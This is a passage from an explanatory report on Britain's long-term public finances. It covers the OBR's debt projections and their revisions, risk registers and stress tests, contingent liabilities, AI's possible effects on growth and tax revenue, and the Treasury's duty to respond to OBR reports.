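| Tax thresholds rise with prices | 150 | 1.1 |
| Higher productivity, spending restrained | 180 | 1.8 |
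| Health costs rise only with ageing and incomes | 190 | 1.8 |
| Benefits other than the state pension rise with prices | 210 | 2.2 |
| State pension rises with earnings | 260 | 3.1 |
| **Baseline** | **300** | **3.8** |
| More births and fewer deaths | 340 | 4.8 |
| Primary deficit in 2030-31 no better than in 2025-26 | about 490 | 7.3 |
| The same, with a major shock every nine years | 540 | 8.2 |
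| Lower productivity, spending not restrained | rises almost 2½ times as fast as in the baseline | 8.6 |

Every scenario in the table leaves a gap, which supports the OBR's view that its conclusion doesn't depend on any one assumption. However, the OBR changes the favourable assumptions one at a time but combines several unfavourable ones. If it had combined the two links to prices, as above, that scenario would have had no gap.

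Projected US debt is also sensitive to growth, and even more so to interest rates. Auerbach and Gale report CBO calculations, based on its 2025 baseline, showing that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would lower debt in 2055 by 43 percentage points of GDP. Interest rates 0.05 points above the baseline in the first year, 0.10 in the second and so on would raise debt by 48 points.

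### How 270% became 300%

The OBR's 2024 projection had debt reaching 270% of GDP and its 2026 projection had it reaching 300%, mostly because the 2024 projection ended two years earlier, in 2073-74. Debt rises so fast at the end of these projections that two more years add over 20 points. When the OBR extended its old projection to 2075-76, it got 294%, so the real increase, before rounding, was about 7 points. *Triple lock, triple trouble* (Alencar, 2026), in the newspaper City AM, was therefore mostly wrong to report that the OBR had raised its debt forecast for 2075 from 270% to 300% because of pension spending, though that is a natural reading of the two headline figures.

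Much larger changes happened to cancel out.

| Change since 2024 | Effect on debt in 2075-76, points of GDP |
|---|---|
| New population projections | +71 |
| Higher defence spending | +41 |
| Lower tax revenue from the move to net zero | +15 |
| Cancelled reform of social care charges | −11 |
| Better starting position in 2030-31 | −39 |
| New age profiles for taxes and spending | −63 |
| Other changes to the model | −7 |

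The increases come to 127 points and the reductions to 120. With slightly different timing, the headline figure could have been 400% or 200%, so the stability of the total is weak evidence that it is reliable.

All the OBR's earlier long-term projections used age profiles that dated largely from the mid-2000s. By the time it replaced them, people were working longer and paying more of their tax at older ages. The OBR also let ageing affect more taxes than before. Together, the newer data and the change of method lowered projected debt by more than the rise in defence spending raised it. The 39-point reduction from a better starting position depends mainly on a primary surplus that the government has planned but not yet achieved.

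American projections change just as easily. In March 2025 the CBO projected that debt would reach 156% of GDP in 2055. A year later it projected 172% for 2055, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), mainly because of the 2025 tax law and higher interest rates. Between those two projections, Auerbach and Gale (2026) estimated in *Then and Now* that debt would reach 183% of GDP in 2054 under the new law, or 199% if Congress made its temporary provisions permanent.

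### How past projections have turned out

The OBR has published long-term projections only since 2011, so none has come close to its end date. Policy changes also make it harder to compare the projections with outcomes for the years that have passed. The assumptions behind them are easier to check, and several have proved inaccurate.

Even population, usually considered the dependable part of a projection, has been revised substantially. The OBR's 2018 and 2024 projections showed the UK population growing throughout the next fifty years, while those of 2022 and 2026 showed it peaking and then falling. The 2026 projection for 2074 is about 10 million lower than the 2024 one, mostly because the national statisticians now put net migration 110,000 a year lower. These errors mostly affect the projected number of workers, since the number of pensioners is more dependable.

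Interest rates have been even harder to project. The average rate on British government debt was about 1¾% between 2012 and 2019, fell to about ½% during the pandemic and reached 4½% in 2025. *An Evaluation of CBO's Projections of Outlays From 1984 to 2021*, by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), identifies interest costs as the agency's least accurate spending projection. The CBO almost always overestimated them because it expected higher interest rates than the government ended up paying.

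That does not mean readers should lower every interest projection. In its 2025 baseline, the CBO expected the average interest rate on US debt to exceed the economy's growth rate from 2046. By the following year, Auerbach and Gale note, it expected this from 2031. Readers who had lowered the 2025 interest projection because of the record up to 2021 would have moved it further from the CBO's later projection.

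The OBR's assumptions about health costs have a more mixed record. Its assumption that these costs grow faster than ageing and incomes can explain still fits the evidence. But the OBR once assumed that healthy life expectancy would rise in step with life expectancy, which recent British data do not support. Gardiner told the Lords that returning to that assumption would cut projected health spending by about 2% of GDP.

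Britain's government debt, measured in an internationally comparable way, has nearly tripled as a share of GDP since 2005, largely because of the financial crisis, the pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The OBR's baseline, which provides the headline figure, includes no shocks. But Tom Josephs, another member of its leading committee, told the Lords that the scenario with regular shocks was "a more plausible central scenario than the one that we call the baseline".

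Governments' plans have also been too optimistic. Josephs said that since the pandemic they have repeatedly planned to cut borrowing from about 5% of GDP to about 2% within five years, but borrowing has stayed at about 5%. The OBR has to base its forecast on announced policy, so it built these plans into one projection after another.

Over shorter periods, the CBO's debt projections have been fairly accurate on average. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Deficit and Debt Projections* reports that they overestimated debt by an average of 0.3% of GDP in the first year covered by a new budget and underestimated it by 0.6% in the sixth. These averages rule out a steady bias, but they don't show that individual projections were accurate, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Errors over six years also reveal little about how accurate a thirty-year projection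 will be. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Hindsight is 20/20* lists recessions and recoveries, shifts in productivity growth and swings in oil prices among the causes of error, and all of these remain difficult to foresee.

The CBO has also tried to quantify its uncertainty. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* (2019) quotes the CBO's estimate of a two-thirds chance that US debt would be between 71% and 175% of GDP in 2039. The CBO's latest projection for 2040, 129%, is near the middle of that range, but the range is more than 100 percentage points wide.

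### Do impossible debt paths mislead?

The OBR itself says that no country could stay on its baseline path, so critics could object that it is publishing a fiction. Readers can easily mistake the 300% debt figure for a prediction, and City AM called it a forecast. The baseline is also inconsistent with the OBR's own model of household saving. In that model, debt on that scale would leave GDP per person 14% lower than if debt stayed stable, because government borrowing would absorb savings that could have paid for private investment. The baseline leaves out this loss and the rise in interest rates that would cause it.

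The American record strengthens the objection. Brookings' *Economic forecasts are bad, budget forecasts delusional* describes how Americans worried about deficits at the end of the 1980s. By the early 2000s, they expected budget surpluses and worried that the Treasury would buy back nearly all its bonds, leaving the central bank without a convenient tool. After tax cuts, wars and recessions, they worried about deficits again. The article was itself optimistic, describing most of the long-term gap as closed and the rest as "readily doable", but US debt has since risen to about 100% of GDP.

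The OBR replies that its projections measure pressure by showing how much taxes or spending would have to change, and that a projection that already included the change could not show this. The reply is sound because governments do sometimes act on warnings, and a warning that leads to action should not come true. The surpluses of the late 1990s followed years of deliberate deficit reduction. But the OBR's near-certainty that some government would act is little help in predicting when. Research by Auerbach and Yagan, which Auerbach and Gale cite, found that between 1984 and 2003 Congress reversed a significant share of increases in projected deficits, but that it stopped doing so over the next twenty years.

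The reply defends the fiscal gap better than it defends the headline debt figure. Debt in the 2070s is largely compounded interest, and moving the end date by two years can change it by more than 20 points. The primary balance is a more useful place to start. A primary deficit of 7.3% of GDP shows how far the government's promised spending would exceed its revenue, and readers can understand it without taking a view on interest rates in 2070.

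### Could AI make early action unnecessary?

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. If AI made the economy grow much faster, a government that raised taxes in 2031 would be taking money from people in the 2030s to help much richer people in the 2070s. Miles accepted before the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that there may be quite a high chance of this. He pointed out that two recent winners of the Nobel Prize in economics disagree completely about AI's effect on productivity. Daron Acemoglu expects it to be negligible, and Philippe Aghion expects it to be transformational. The OBR allows for a moderate effect, which Miles said would look "ludicrously pessimistic" to the optimists.

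The OBR cites estimates that AI will add between under 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Adding the highest estimate to the baseline rate of 1.4% gives 2.2%, the rate that Miles said would keep debt stable if governments didn't spend all the proceeds. The baseline already includes part of the AI effect, so the true total would be slightly lower. But the estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the effect could exceed 0.8 points.

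AI could also help by making hospitals more productive, which might bring debt in 2075-76 down to about 190% of GDP even without faster growth elsewhere.

But AI could weaken the tax base at the same time. In one OBR scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075-76 and profits replace them. The average tax rate is 46% on wages and salaries but only 27% on profits, so the government would lose nearly 4% of GDP in revenue. The OBR describes this scenario as highly stylised, and a future government could tax profits more. Still, the scenario shows that a richer country would not automatically have healthier public finances.

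Miles answered the case for waiting by asking "do you really want to roll the dice for a future generation". If growth disappointed, young people and those not yet born would have to make the adjustment. He called this almost a moral question, and the arithmetic suggests he was right. The OBR's claim that early action costs half as much compares yearly amounts, 3.8% of GDP for 45 years against about 8% for 24. The totals are much closer, at 171% and 192% of one year's GDP. On those totals alone, even a one-in-five chance that AI would remove the need for action would favour waiting.

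But the totals leave out important costs. Higher debt in the meantime would probably raise interest rates and leave less room to borrow in a crisis, and large tax rises do disproportionately more economic harm than small ones. Waiting also puts the burden on taxpayers when they can least afford it. Those in the 2050s will have little adjusting to do if AI brings rapid growth and makes them rich, but will face the full 8% if it doesn't and they are poorer than the optimists hoped. Acting early works like insurance against that outcome, and a government can reverse a tax rise that proves unnecessary.

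A short wait is easier to defend. By the fiscal gap formula, a five-year delay would raise the necessary improvement from 3.8% of GDP to about 4.3%, and evidence about AI might arrive in that time. Miles suggested watching for companies that expect strong demand but sharply reduce hiring, and in July 2026 he saw no obvious sign of this. But in 2031 a government could make the same case for waiting again, and British governments have been postponing planned cuts in borrowing since the pandemic.

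## Risk registers and stress tests

The Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR's) baseline includes no recession, war or banking crisis before 2076. According to the OBR's *Fiscal risks report* (2017), no decade since 1970 has passed without a recession. The chance of a recession in any five-year period is about one in two, and the chance of a financial crisis is about one in four.

Good and bad surprises don't cancel out, so a smooth path isn't a fair average. Recessions surprise forecasters by more than booms do, and governments usually spend part of the gain when a forecast improves but borrow more when it gets worse. The OBR found only five occasions between 2010 and mid-2025 on which a government tightened policy enough to fully offset a worse forecast. Debt therefore tends to jump in a crisis and stay high. It rose by 29% of GDP between 2007-08 and 2009-10, and by 16% between 2018-19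 and 2020-21.

Fiscal analysts use two tools to study the risks that a smooth projection omits. A risk register is an up-to-date list of risks, with the likelihood, size, owner and treatment of each. A stress test calculates how a specified severe shock would affect the public finances.

### What a register entry contains

In the UK Government's *Managing Fiscal Risks*, the Treasury counted 57 risks in the OBR's first register, from 2017. The OBR asked whether each risk would come from a sudden shock, such as a banking collapse, or a slow pressure, such as the decline of smoking, which erodes tobacco duty. It also separated external risks from those a government chooses to take on, such as guarantees for home loans, because a government can withdraw from risks it has chosen.

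The OBR sorted likelihood into five bands: very low (under 10%), low (10–40%), medium (40–60%), high (60–90%) and very high (over 90%). Its forecast already includes anything it thinks more likely than not, so it rated most risks to the forecast as low or medium. Policy risks are the exception, because the OBR has to assume governments will do what they have announced. In 2017, for example, official policy was to raise fuel duty every year with inflation. Governments had cancelled or postponed the rise every year since 2010, so the OBR rated another cancellation as very likely.

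To compare the sizes of the risks, the OBR estimated each one's effect on government debt. These were some of its rough estimates for the five years from 2017.

| Risk | Likelihood | Added debt by 2021-22, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Low | over 20 |
| Typical recession | Medium | 14 |
| Productivity growth stays weak | Medium | 8 |
| Net migration falls to 105,000 a year | Medium | 1½ |
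| Health spending exceeds plans | High | 1 |
| Fuel duty rises cancelled | Very high | under 1 |

The OBR decided against ranking the risks by multiplying the two columns because this would give "a spurious impression of precision". On that measure, a recession would score about 7 (half of 14) and a financial crisis at least 5. Multiplying would also hide the difference between a small loss that happens almost every year and a rare one that could overwhelm the budget.

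The ratings depend heavily on the time horizon, so the OBR assessed risks over both five years and fifty. If the chance of a financial crisis is one in four in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one crisis in fifty years is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%. Slow pressures grow even more with time. The OBR put the pressure from health spending at 1% of GDP over five years, but it expected health and social care together to add more than 150% of GDP to debt over fifty.

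An entry should also record which other risks share its cause. For example, inflation-adjusted house prices have fallen in every British recession, so revenue from taxes on property sales drops just as the government may have to pay out on housing guarantees.

Someone also has to be responsible for each risk. In the system the OBR described in 2017, the Treasury was responsible for overall fiscal risk. Departments managed their own risks within their spending limits and had to tell the Treasury about pressures they could not contain. Risk groups within the Treasury reported to the Treasury's management board every quarter.

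The last field is treatment. The Treasury's guidance lists four options, the "four Ts": tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to the private sector, or terminate the activity that creates it. A transfer can still leave the government bearing the risk. After statisticians reclassified housing associations, which provide social housing, as part of the public sector, the associations' debts counted as government debt. The government then loosened its legal control over them so that the statisticians might move them back to the private sector. The OBR pointed out that a future government would probably feel just as obliged to rescue a failing association, however its debt was classified.

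### One entry from 2017 to 2025

In 2017 the OBR rated the likelihood of higher interest costs as medium. The Bank of England then held about a third of all government bonds not linked to inflation. It had bought them by creating reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks keep at the Bank and that earn its short-term interest rate. In effect, the public sector had swapped long-term, fixed-rate debt for debt whose cost changes as soon as the Bank changes its rate. Total debt had also more than doubled as a share of GDP since the financial crisis. The OBR calculated that interest spending was four times as sensitive to interest rates as just before the crisis, and it named rising rates and surprise inflation as the main dangers.

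Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, and interest rates rose to their highest level in fifteen years. In its 2023 edition the OBR recorded that the risk of higher inflation and interest rates had crystallised, meaning it had come true, but kept the entry open. By 2025 the risk was still high, but its main cause was changing. The Bank held fewer bonds, while the government was selling more short-dated ones, which it has to replace sooner at whatever rate investors then demand. The average maturity of the debt had fallen from over 16 years in 2017-18 to under 15 in 2023-24.

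This is a good record for a risk register. The OBR identified the weakness five years before it did serious damage, though the OBR did not foresee the energy crisis that exposed it.

### Contingent liabilities

Some of the hardest risks to see are contingent liabilities, which are obligations that a government must meet only if a particular event happens. For example, a government that guarantees a company's loan pays the lender only if the company fails to repay it. Until it has to pay, the guarantee usually does not count towards government debt, so ministers can support a project without appearing to spend anything.

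Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues built a dataset at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of more than 200 cases in which contingent liabilities fell due in 80 countries between 1990 and 2014 (*Fiscal Costs of Hidden Deficits*, 2016). That is roughly one case per country per decade. The average cost was 6% of GDP, and the largest bank rescues cost as much as 40%, according to Bova and colleagues' *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (2016). They also found that the cases were correlated and tended to come during crises and sharp slowdowns, when governments can least afford them.

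Many of these obligations are not written in any contract. An explicit liability is a legal commitment, such as a signed guarantee. An implicit liability exists because people expect the government to help, for example when a large bank fails or an earthquake damages a city. Clements, Debrun and colleagues (2016), in *Shocks to the Purse*, report that, apart from shocks to the whole economy, most fiscal shocks have come from implicit liabilities. The 2010 Canterbury earthquake, for example, cost New Zealand about 5% of GDP.

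Official British figures cover explicit promises much better. UK Government Investments, a state body that advises on such commitments, valued them at £250 billion in March 2025, or 8.5% of GDP. The OBR's 2025 report attributes £115 billion of this to cleaning up nuclear sites, £58 billion to compensation for medical negligence, and only £20 billion, about 0.7% of GDP, to guarantees and insurance for the private sector. A one-year recession would add about £10 billion to the expected costs.

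That is much smaller than the IMF's average of 6%, mainly because the British total excludes the cost of rescuing institutions that the government has never formally promised to save, such as water companies. The OBR estimates that bringing water companies into the public sector would raise the government's net financial liabilities by £78 billion. The Treasury issued guidance on managing implicit liabilities in November 2025, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report*.

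The valuations can also be misleading. In 2023 the official total was £514 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. Most of the fall came from a higher discount rate, the interest rate that analysts use to convert future costs into today's money. The rate rose from 0.95% to 4.72%, which greatly reduced the present value of costs due decades from now but did not make nuclear sites any cheaper to clean up.

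### The 2017 stress test

A register lists risks one at a time, so it cannot show what happens when several occur together. For its 2017 stress test, the OBR used a scenario that the Bank of England had designed to check whether commercial banks could survive a severe downturn. In the scenario, the world economy slumps, investors become less willing to hold British assets, and the pound falls by 30%. GDP drops by 4.7% within a year, unemployment reaches 9.5%, and house prices fall by a third. The weak pound pushes inflation above 5%, so the Bank raises its interest rate to 4% despite the recession.

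The OBR then had to add assumptions that a stress test for banks leaves out. It assumed that most of the lost output would never return, leaving GDP 9.2% below its forecast after five years, and that the government would neither stimulate the economy nor cut its deficit. It also assumed that contingent liabilities would fall due. Company rescues would cost £94 billion at their peak, half as much as in the 2008 crisis, and housing and other guarantees would cost £1 billion. Finally, it assumed that the government would lose £25 billion in tax cases unrelated to the recession, because such losses can also occur during a crisis.

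Debt reached 114% of GDP in 2021-22, compared with 80% in the OBR's forecast, and the deficit reached 8.1% instead of 0.7%. The table shows where the extra borrowing in that year came from.

| Source of extra borrowing in 2021-22 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Higher debt interest | 66 |
| Higher welfare spending | 15 |
| Other spending | 9 |
| Lower tax and other revenue | 69 |
| **Total, after rounding** | **158** |

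As the OBR admitted, a fiscal model given a weaker economy is bound to show weaker public finances. The test was useful for showing where the extra borrowing would come from. Interest alone accounted for about 40% of it, whereas after 2008 the damage had come mainly from lost revenue. The test also showed that higher inflation would add less to welfare spending than it once had, because most working-age benefits were frozen and their recipients would bear the cost instead.

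The next real crisis was the pandemic, which pushed borrowing to 15% of GDP in 2020-21, almost twice the deficit at the end of the stress test. The OBR's 2017 charts of the main risks did not include a pandemic, nor did its list of major risks it had yet to analyse, which included wars, climate change and cyber-attacks. The combination of high inflation and rising interest rates that it had tested came later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

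The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has since tried other scenarios. Its *Fiscal risks report* (2019) used an IMF scenario in which Britain left the European Union without a deal. In 2022 the OBR tested a trade war, a major cyber-attack and pressure for more defence spending, and presented them as unlikely but severe. By July 2025 it reported that all three had happened "in some form". It had anticipated the kinds of trouble better than their scale. The cyber-attack in the test disabled critical infrastructure and cut GDP by 1.6%, whereas the 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost the company about £300 million.

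### Repeated shocks and rising interest rates

A five-year test of one crisis is little help in judging a fifty-year projection, because several crises are likely over that time. In 2026 the OBR therefore built a set of long-term scenarios, adding one problem at a time. If the primary deficit does not improve by 2030-31, projected debt in 2075-76 is about 490% of GDP instead of 300%. Adding a major shock every nine years raises it by about another 50 percentage points.

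The shocks add surprisingly little to debt compared with the weak start. One shock every nine years means about five between 2031 and 2076, each adding an average of 10 points. Debt rose by much more than that around the financial crisis and the pandemic, although some of that borrowing would have happened anyway. The scenario may therefore be too mild, but it still shows that running a deficit every year can do more harm over half a century than a series of crises.

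In the next scenario, rising debt also raises interest rates. Higher rates increase the deficit, which adds to the debt and pushes rates up again. This effect strengthens as debt grows, because one extra percentage point of interest on all of the debt costs about 1% of GDP a year when debt is 95% of GDP, and more than 5% when debt is 540%. The OBR describes the resulting path as clearly unsustainable and plots it on a chart whose scale runs to 1,100% of GDP.

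Investors might also react suddenly. The OBR explored this in a "lost investor confidence" scenario in its 2021 *Fiscal risks report*, and referred back to it in 2026 as a reason to act early. The fiscal gap, the correction needed to meet a debt target, excludes this risk, so it understates the benefit of reducing debt sooner. A loss of confidence is also among the worst kinds of interest-rate shock, because it doesn't bring the extra tax revenue that helps to pay the interest when rates rise due to fast economic growth.

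Long-dated bonds give the British government some protection against rising interest rates. A lasting increase of one percentage point in the rates on new bonds would eventually cost about 1% of GDP a year, but only after the government had replaced all its existing bonds, which takes many years. The cost would rise much faster if the government had to borrow heavily at the time, as it usually does in a crisis. The scenario can help officials prepare for such a crisis, but they cannot use it to work out how much debt would trigger one.

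### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025, the same day as the OBR's latest register. The analysis is the government's first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks of every kind, and it complements the National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as floods and attacks. The government defines a chronic risk as a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, community, way of life or national security. Chronic risks can also make emergencies more likely, as climate change does with floods.

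The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose 26 risks for the *Chronic Risks Analysis* after consulting departments and outside experts. The risks include antimicrobial resistance, population ageing and reliance on global supply chains. The two offices gathered published evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped its links to other risks. Each entry gives a definition, current evidence, examples of who or what is vulnerable, possible mitigations and the other benefits of acting. It then describes likely short-term developments and longer-term uncertainties. One risk, end-to-end encryption, has no entry because officials were still reviewing it.

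The entries in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* have no likelihood scores because, the government says, conventional estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting risks. This is sensible up to a point, since it makes little sense to ask how likely the population is to age when it is already ageing. But the OBR's register solves the problem by estimating how large the effect will be in five and fifty years. Without a comparable measure, readers of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* cannot easily tell which of two risks deserves money first. The government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, and unless it adds such a measure, it will be hard to tell whether a risk has grown between editions.

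The map of links, which shows how many risks and vulnerabilities each chronic risk directly affects, is more useful. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 but is affected by only two other chronic risks, so the authors conclude that governments have to tackle it directly. However, the number of links doesn't measure their strength, and a few strong links could matter more than many weak ones.

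The entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber-attacks and the concentration of power in a few companies. It also includes the risk that automation could reduce income tax revenue if fewer people have jobs. According to the entry, AI may more often assist workers than fully replace them, but the extent of job losses is uncertain and employment should be monitored. Its examples of mitigation include the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems for the government, but no measures to protect the tax base.

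None of the 26 risks is a general loss of human influence over the economy or the state. The entry on technology companies comes closest. According to that entry, dominant firms might threaten to leave unless governments give them low taxes and light regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control", and two companies had 70–90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. That share could be tracked from year to year, but the entry sets no level at which anyone would have to act.

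The government has continued its work on AI separately, and in June 2026 it published the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which officials can use to test their policies. The five scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

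### How registers fail

A risk register achieves little if nobody has to deal with the risks on it. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* names no one as responsible for its risks and notes that the mitigations it lists may not be current policy. Even a risk with a precise cost can lack an effective owner. English councils have overspent for years on children with special educational needs, and a temporary rule lets them leave these deficits out when they balance their budgets. In 2025 the OBR expected the deficits to total £4.6 billion by March 2026. The government had just extended the rule to 2027-28 without saying who would pay when it ended.

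Scores can also become uninformative. The OBR's low band runs from 10% to 40%, so a risk could become three times as likely without changing its rating. In the 2025 register, 20 ratings had not changed since 2023, while 12 risks had increased and 9 had decreased. Many of the unchanged ratings may have been correct, but a slow-building risk such as ageing will be rated "high" in every edition, and readers soon stop noticing it. They would learn more from its size and the time left to respond cheaply than from its likelihood.

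The most dangerous mistake in a risk register is to treat connected risks as separate. Suppose a government has given ten guarantees, each with a 10% chance of costing it 2% of GDP. The expected cost is 2% of GDP whether or not the risks are connected. If they are independent, the chance that the government has to pay out on all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same banking system, that chance could be as high as one in ten, and the bill would be 20% of GDP. The register's ten entries would look the same in both cases. Bova and colleagues' evidence that real liabilities fall due together suggests that governments should plan for something closer to the connected case.

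## Publishing the report and obliging the government to answer

One way to get governments to act on a list of risks is to make ministers reply to it. A duty to respond obliges a government to answer a report in public within a set time. The Treasury has such a duty towards the OBR's long-term reports, and it does reply, but it has much freedom to choose when to reply and which warnings to leave out.

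### From statute to publication

According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the 2011 act that requires the OBR to report on sustainability also lets it see any government information it reasonably needs and demand explanations from the people who hold it. The Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry for the House of Commons, must consent before anyone can appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's three leaders. A chancellor who disliked a projection therefore couldn't withhold the data or replace the OBR's leaders at will.

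A chancellor can still be slow to fill a vacancy. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to the November forecast. That left only Tom Josephs and David Miles to lead the OBR for the rest of the financial year. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, so they were also responsible for the 2026 report.

The duty to respond comes from the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which also contains the government's fiscal rules and its guidance to the OBR. The OBR's *Government's response to the 2017 Fiscal risks report* describes the Treasury as "legally committed" to respond. The Treasury drafts the Charter, and Parliament debates and votes on it. HM Treasury's *Updated Charter February 2026* (2026) explains that, under the 2011 act, the Treasury must publish any change to its guidance to the OBR at least 28 days in advance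 and may not tell the OBR which methods to use. It cannot, for example, order the OBR to assume faster productivity growth. The duty to respond is less protected, because a government with a majority could probably vote it out of the Charter without passing a new act.

The OBR worked with Treasury officials throughout the preparation of its 2026 report. It sent them its main conclusions on 1 July and the final text on 3 July, four days before publication. The foreword gives these dates, and in it the OBR's leaders state that no minister, adviser or official pressed them to change anything. Andy King, a former member of the OBR's leading committee, told a Lords Economic Affairs Committee hearing in December 2025 (transcribed in *The UK's fiscal framework*, 2025) that early warning is valuable because, in his experience, the Treasury copes with bad news much better than with surprises.

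Early access also gives ministers time to prepare a defence. On the day the 2025 report came out, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, issued a written statement about recent trade deals, higher defence spending and a review of pension investment, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. All three reappeared in the formal response four months later.

Josephs and Miles (2026) presented the findings of the *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* to the public on 7 July and took questions online. The timing was politically awkward because Andy Burnham was expecting to become prime minister. In the IPPR's *OBR fiscal risks report* (2026), an economist at the think tank welcomed Burnham's commitment to the fiscal rules but used the OBR's findings to argue that the rules reward short-term results and penalise investment.

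Two weeks later, the OBR's leaders answered questions from the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*OBR*, 2026). Its chair, Lord Wood, said the committee had called for more publicity for the report and wanted to lead by example. Lord Butler, another member, asked whether the government's medium-term targets encouraged complacency. Josephs agreed that meeting the targets was necessary but would not stop debt from becoming unsustainable in the long run.

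### The Treasury's answer to the 2025 report

HM Treasury published its *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) on 26 November 2025, the day of the Budget. The OBR's report had concentrated on pensions, climate change and the public sector balance sheet, which shows what the state owns and owes. The Treasury's 32-paragraph response also covers its fiscal rules, economic growth and several entries in the OBR's risk register.

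Some of the replies included new measures. The Treasury published its first comprehensive framework for managing public assets and liabilities, and announced guidance on implicit liabilities and a £15 million fund to develop ways of limiting them. Bank rescues after the financial crisis used £137 billion of public money, so even a slightly smaller bill next time would save many times the fund's cost.

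The Budget also introduced the new charge on electric cars. The OBR had identified lost fuel duty as the largest single cost of net zero to the public finances, so the Treasury was responding to a specific warning. The charge will replace only about a quarter of the lost revenue.

Another new measure could increase the risk that the government has to refinance too much debt at once. Because pension funds want fewer long-dated government bonds, the Treasury promised to consult in January 2026 on expanding the market for Treasury bills, which the government has to repay within a year. Selling more bills would shorten the average life of British debt. The Treasury then cited that long average life as protection against refinancing risk, without discussing the conflict.

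Much of the rest of the response restates existing policy. On pensions, the Treasury listed an investment review from May, as well as a new Pensions Commission and a review of the state pension age, which ministers had both announced in July. A 2014 act already required regular reviews of the pension age. On health, the Treasury cited its ten-year plan for the NHS, also from July, and on defence it repeated the promise to spend 2.6% of GDP from 2027. Having these policies in one place is useful, but Parliament cannot tell from the list whether the OBR's report changed any of them.

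The Treasury did not mention the triple lock, although pensions were one of the OBR's main subjects. Gardiner later told the Lords that the 2025 report included a scenario in which inflation and earnings stayed as volatile as they have been since 2010. In that scenario, the triple lock would add a further 1.5% to 2% of GDP to spending. The Treasury also did not mention the deficits that English councils have run up on special educational needs.

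The Treasury's response also omits the main debt projection. In 2025 the OBR repeated that debt would exceed 270% of GDP by the early 2070s, according to AJ Bell's *UK public finances on 'unsustainable' path*. The Treasury instead cited a favourable scenario from the OBR's 2024 report, in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year and debt stays below 100% of GDP for fifty years. The Treasury described this as a return to the growth rates before the financial crisis, but growth has been far slower since. Anyone who read only the Treasury's response would not learn that this scenario was an exception.

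The Treasury was franker about the cost of borrowing, acknowledging that Britain faced the highest borrowing costs in the G7. It also calculated that every extra £1 billion the government borrows to spend today will add £150 million to annual interest payments in thirty years' time. That is about three times the interest on £1 billion at current rates, presumably because the government would also borrow to pay the interest.

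### The earlier response, and the missing one

HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) was less direct. The OBR's 2024 report covered health, climate damage and the fifty-year projections, but the Treasury gave no long-term debt figure in reply. It mainly described its fiscal rules, which cover no more than five years. Its replies on health and climate consisted largely of spending plans from the Spending Review published the same month.

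It did make one precise promise, that reforms to incapacity and disability benefits would save £4.8 billion in 2029-30, partly through a stricter test for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. Five months later, the Treasury did not mention the £4.8 billion or explain what had happened to that saving. It wrote that a review was considering how Personal Independence Payment could give better value for money, and it counted a £2 billion saving in 2030-31 from better administration and less fraud and error. Parliament could follow such changes more easily if each response had to start by reporting progress on the promises in the last one.

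The Treasury's responses have varied as much in timing as in content. When the 2025 report came out, Reeves told Parliament that the government had to respond within a year.

| OBR report | Treasury response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 11 June 2025 | 9 months |
| 8 July 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 4½ months |
| 7 July 2026 | No sign of one by early December 2026 | – |

The nine-month response met the deadline, but it came less than four weeks before the OBR's next report, too late for the OBR to examine it in any depth in that report. Publishing the response on Budget day lets ministers present new taxes and spending as part of their answer, but journalists and MPs then have a whole Budget to read on the same day.

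The Treasury still has until July 2027 to answer the 2026 report. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October, ruled out broad-based tax rises and left the longer-term vision to a future 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. The Institute for Government's *John Healey's underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) criticises the new chancellor for this delay. A change of prime minister is a reasonable excuse for taking longer, but the OBR calculated the cost of delay in its 2026 report.

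### Why the five-year forecast gets more attention

Sir Robert Chote, who chaired the OBR for its first decade, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in December 2025 of his "occasional frustration" that the OBR's five-year forecasts get far more attention than its long-term reports. Part of the difficulty, he said, is that the long-term conclusion is generally the same and some of the material is complicated. The OBR has tried shorter summaries, videos and social media, but Chote thought it would also help if the Commons Treasury Committee regularly questioned people about the reports. He recalled that some Treasury responses were detailed and enthusiastic while others were "rather more terse and rudimentary".

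The stronger reason is probably that the five-year forecast has immediate consequences. The OBR uses it to judge whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules, and a bad result can lead a chancellor to raise taxes within weeks. King said people care most about a single number, the headroom, the margin by which the government is on course to meet its rules. The long-term report has no equivalent. In the Charter the government promises to "seek to improve sustainability over time", but it breaks no rule if projected debt for the 2070s goes up.

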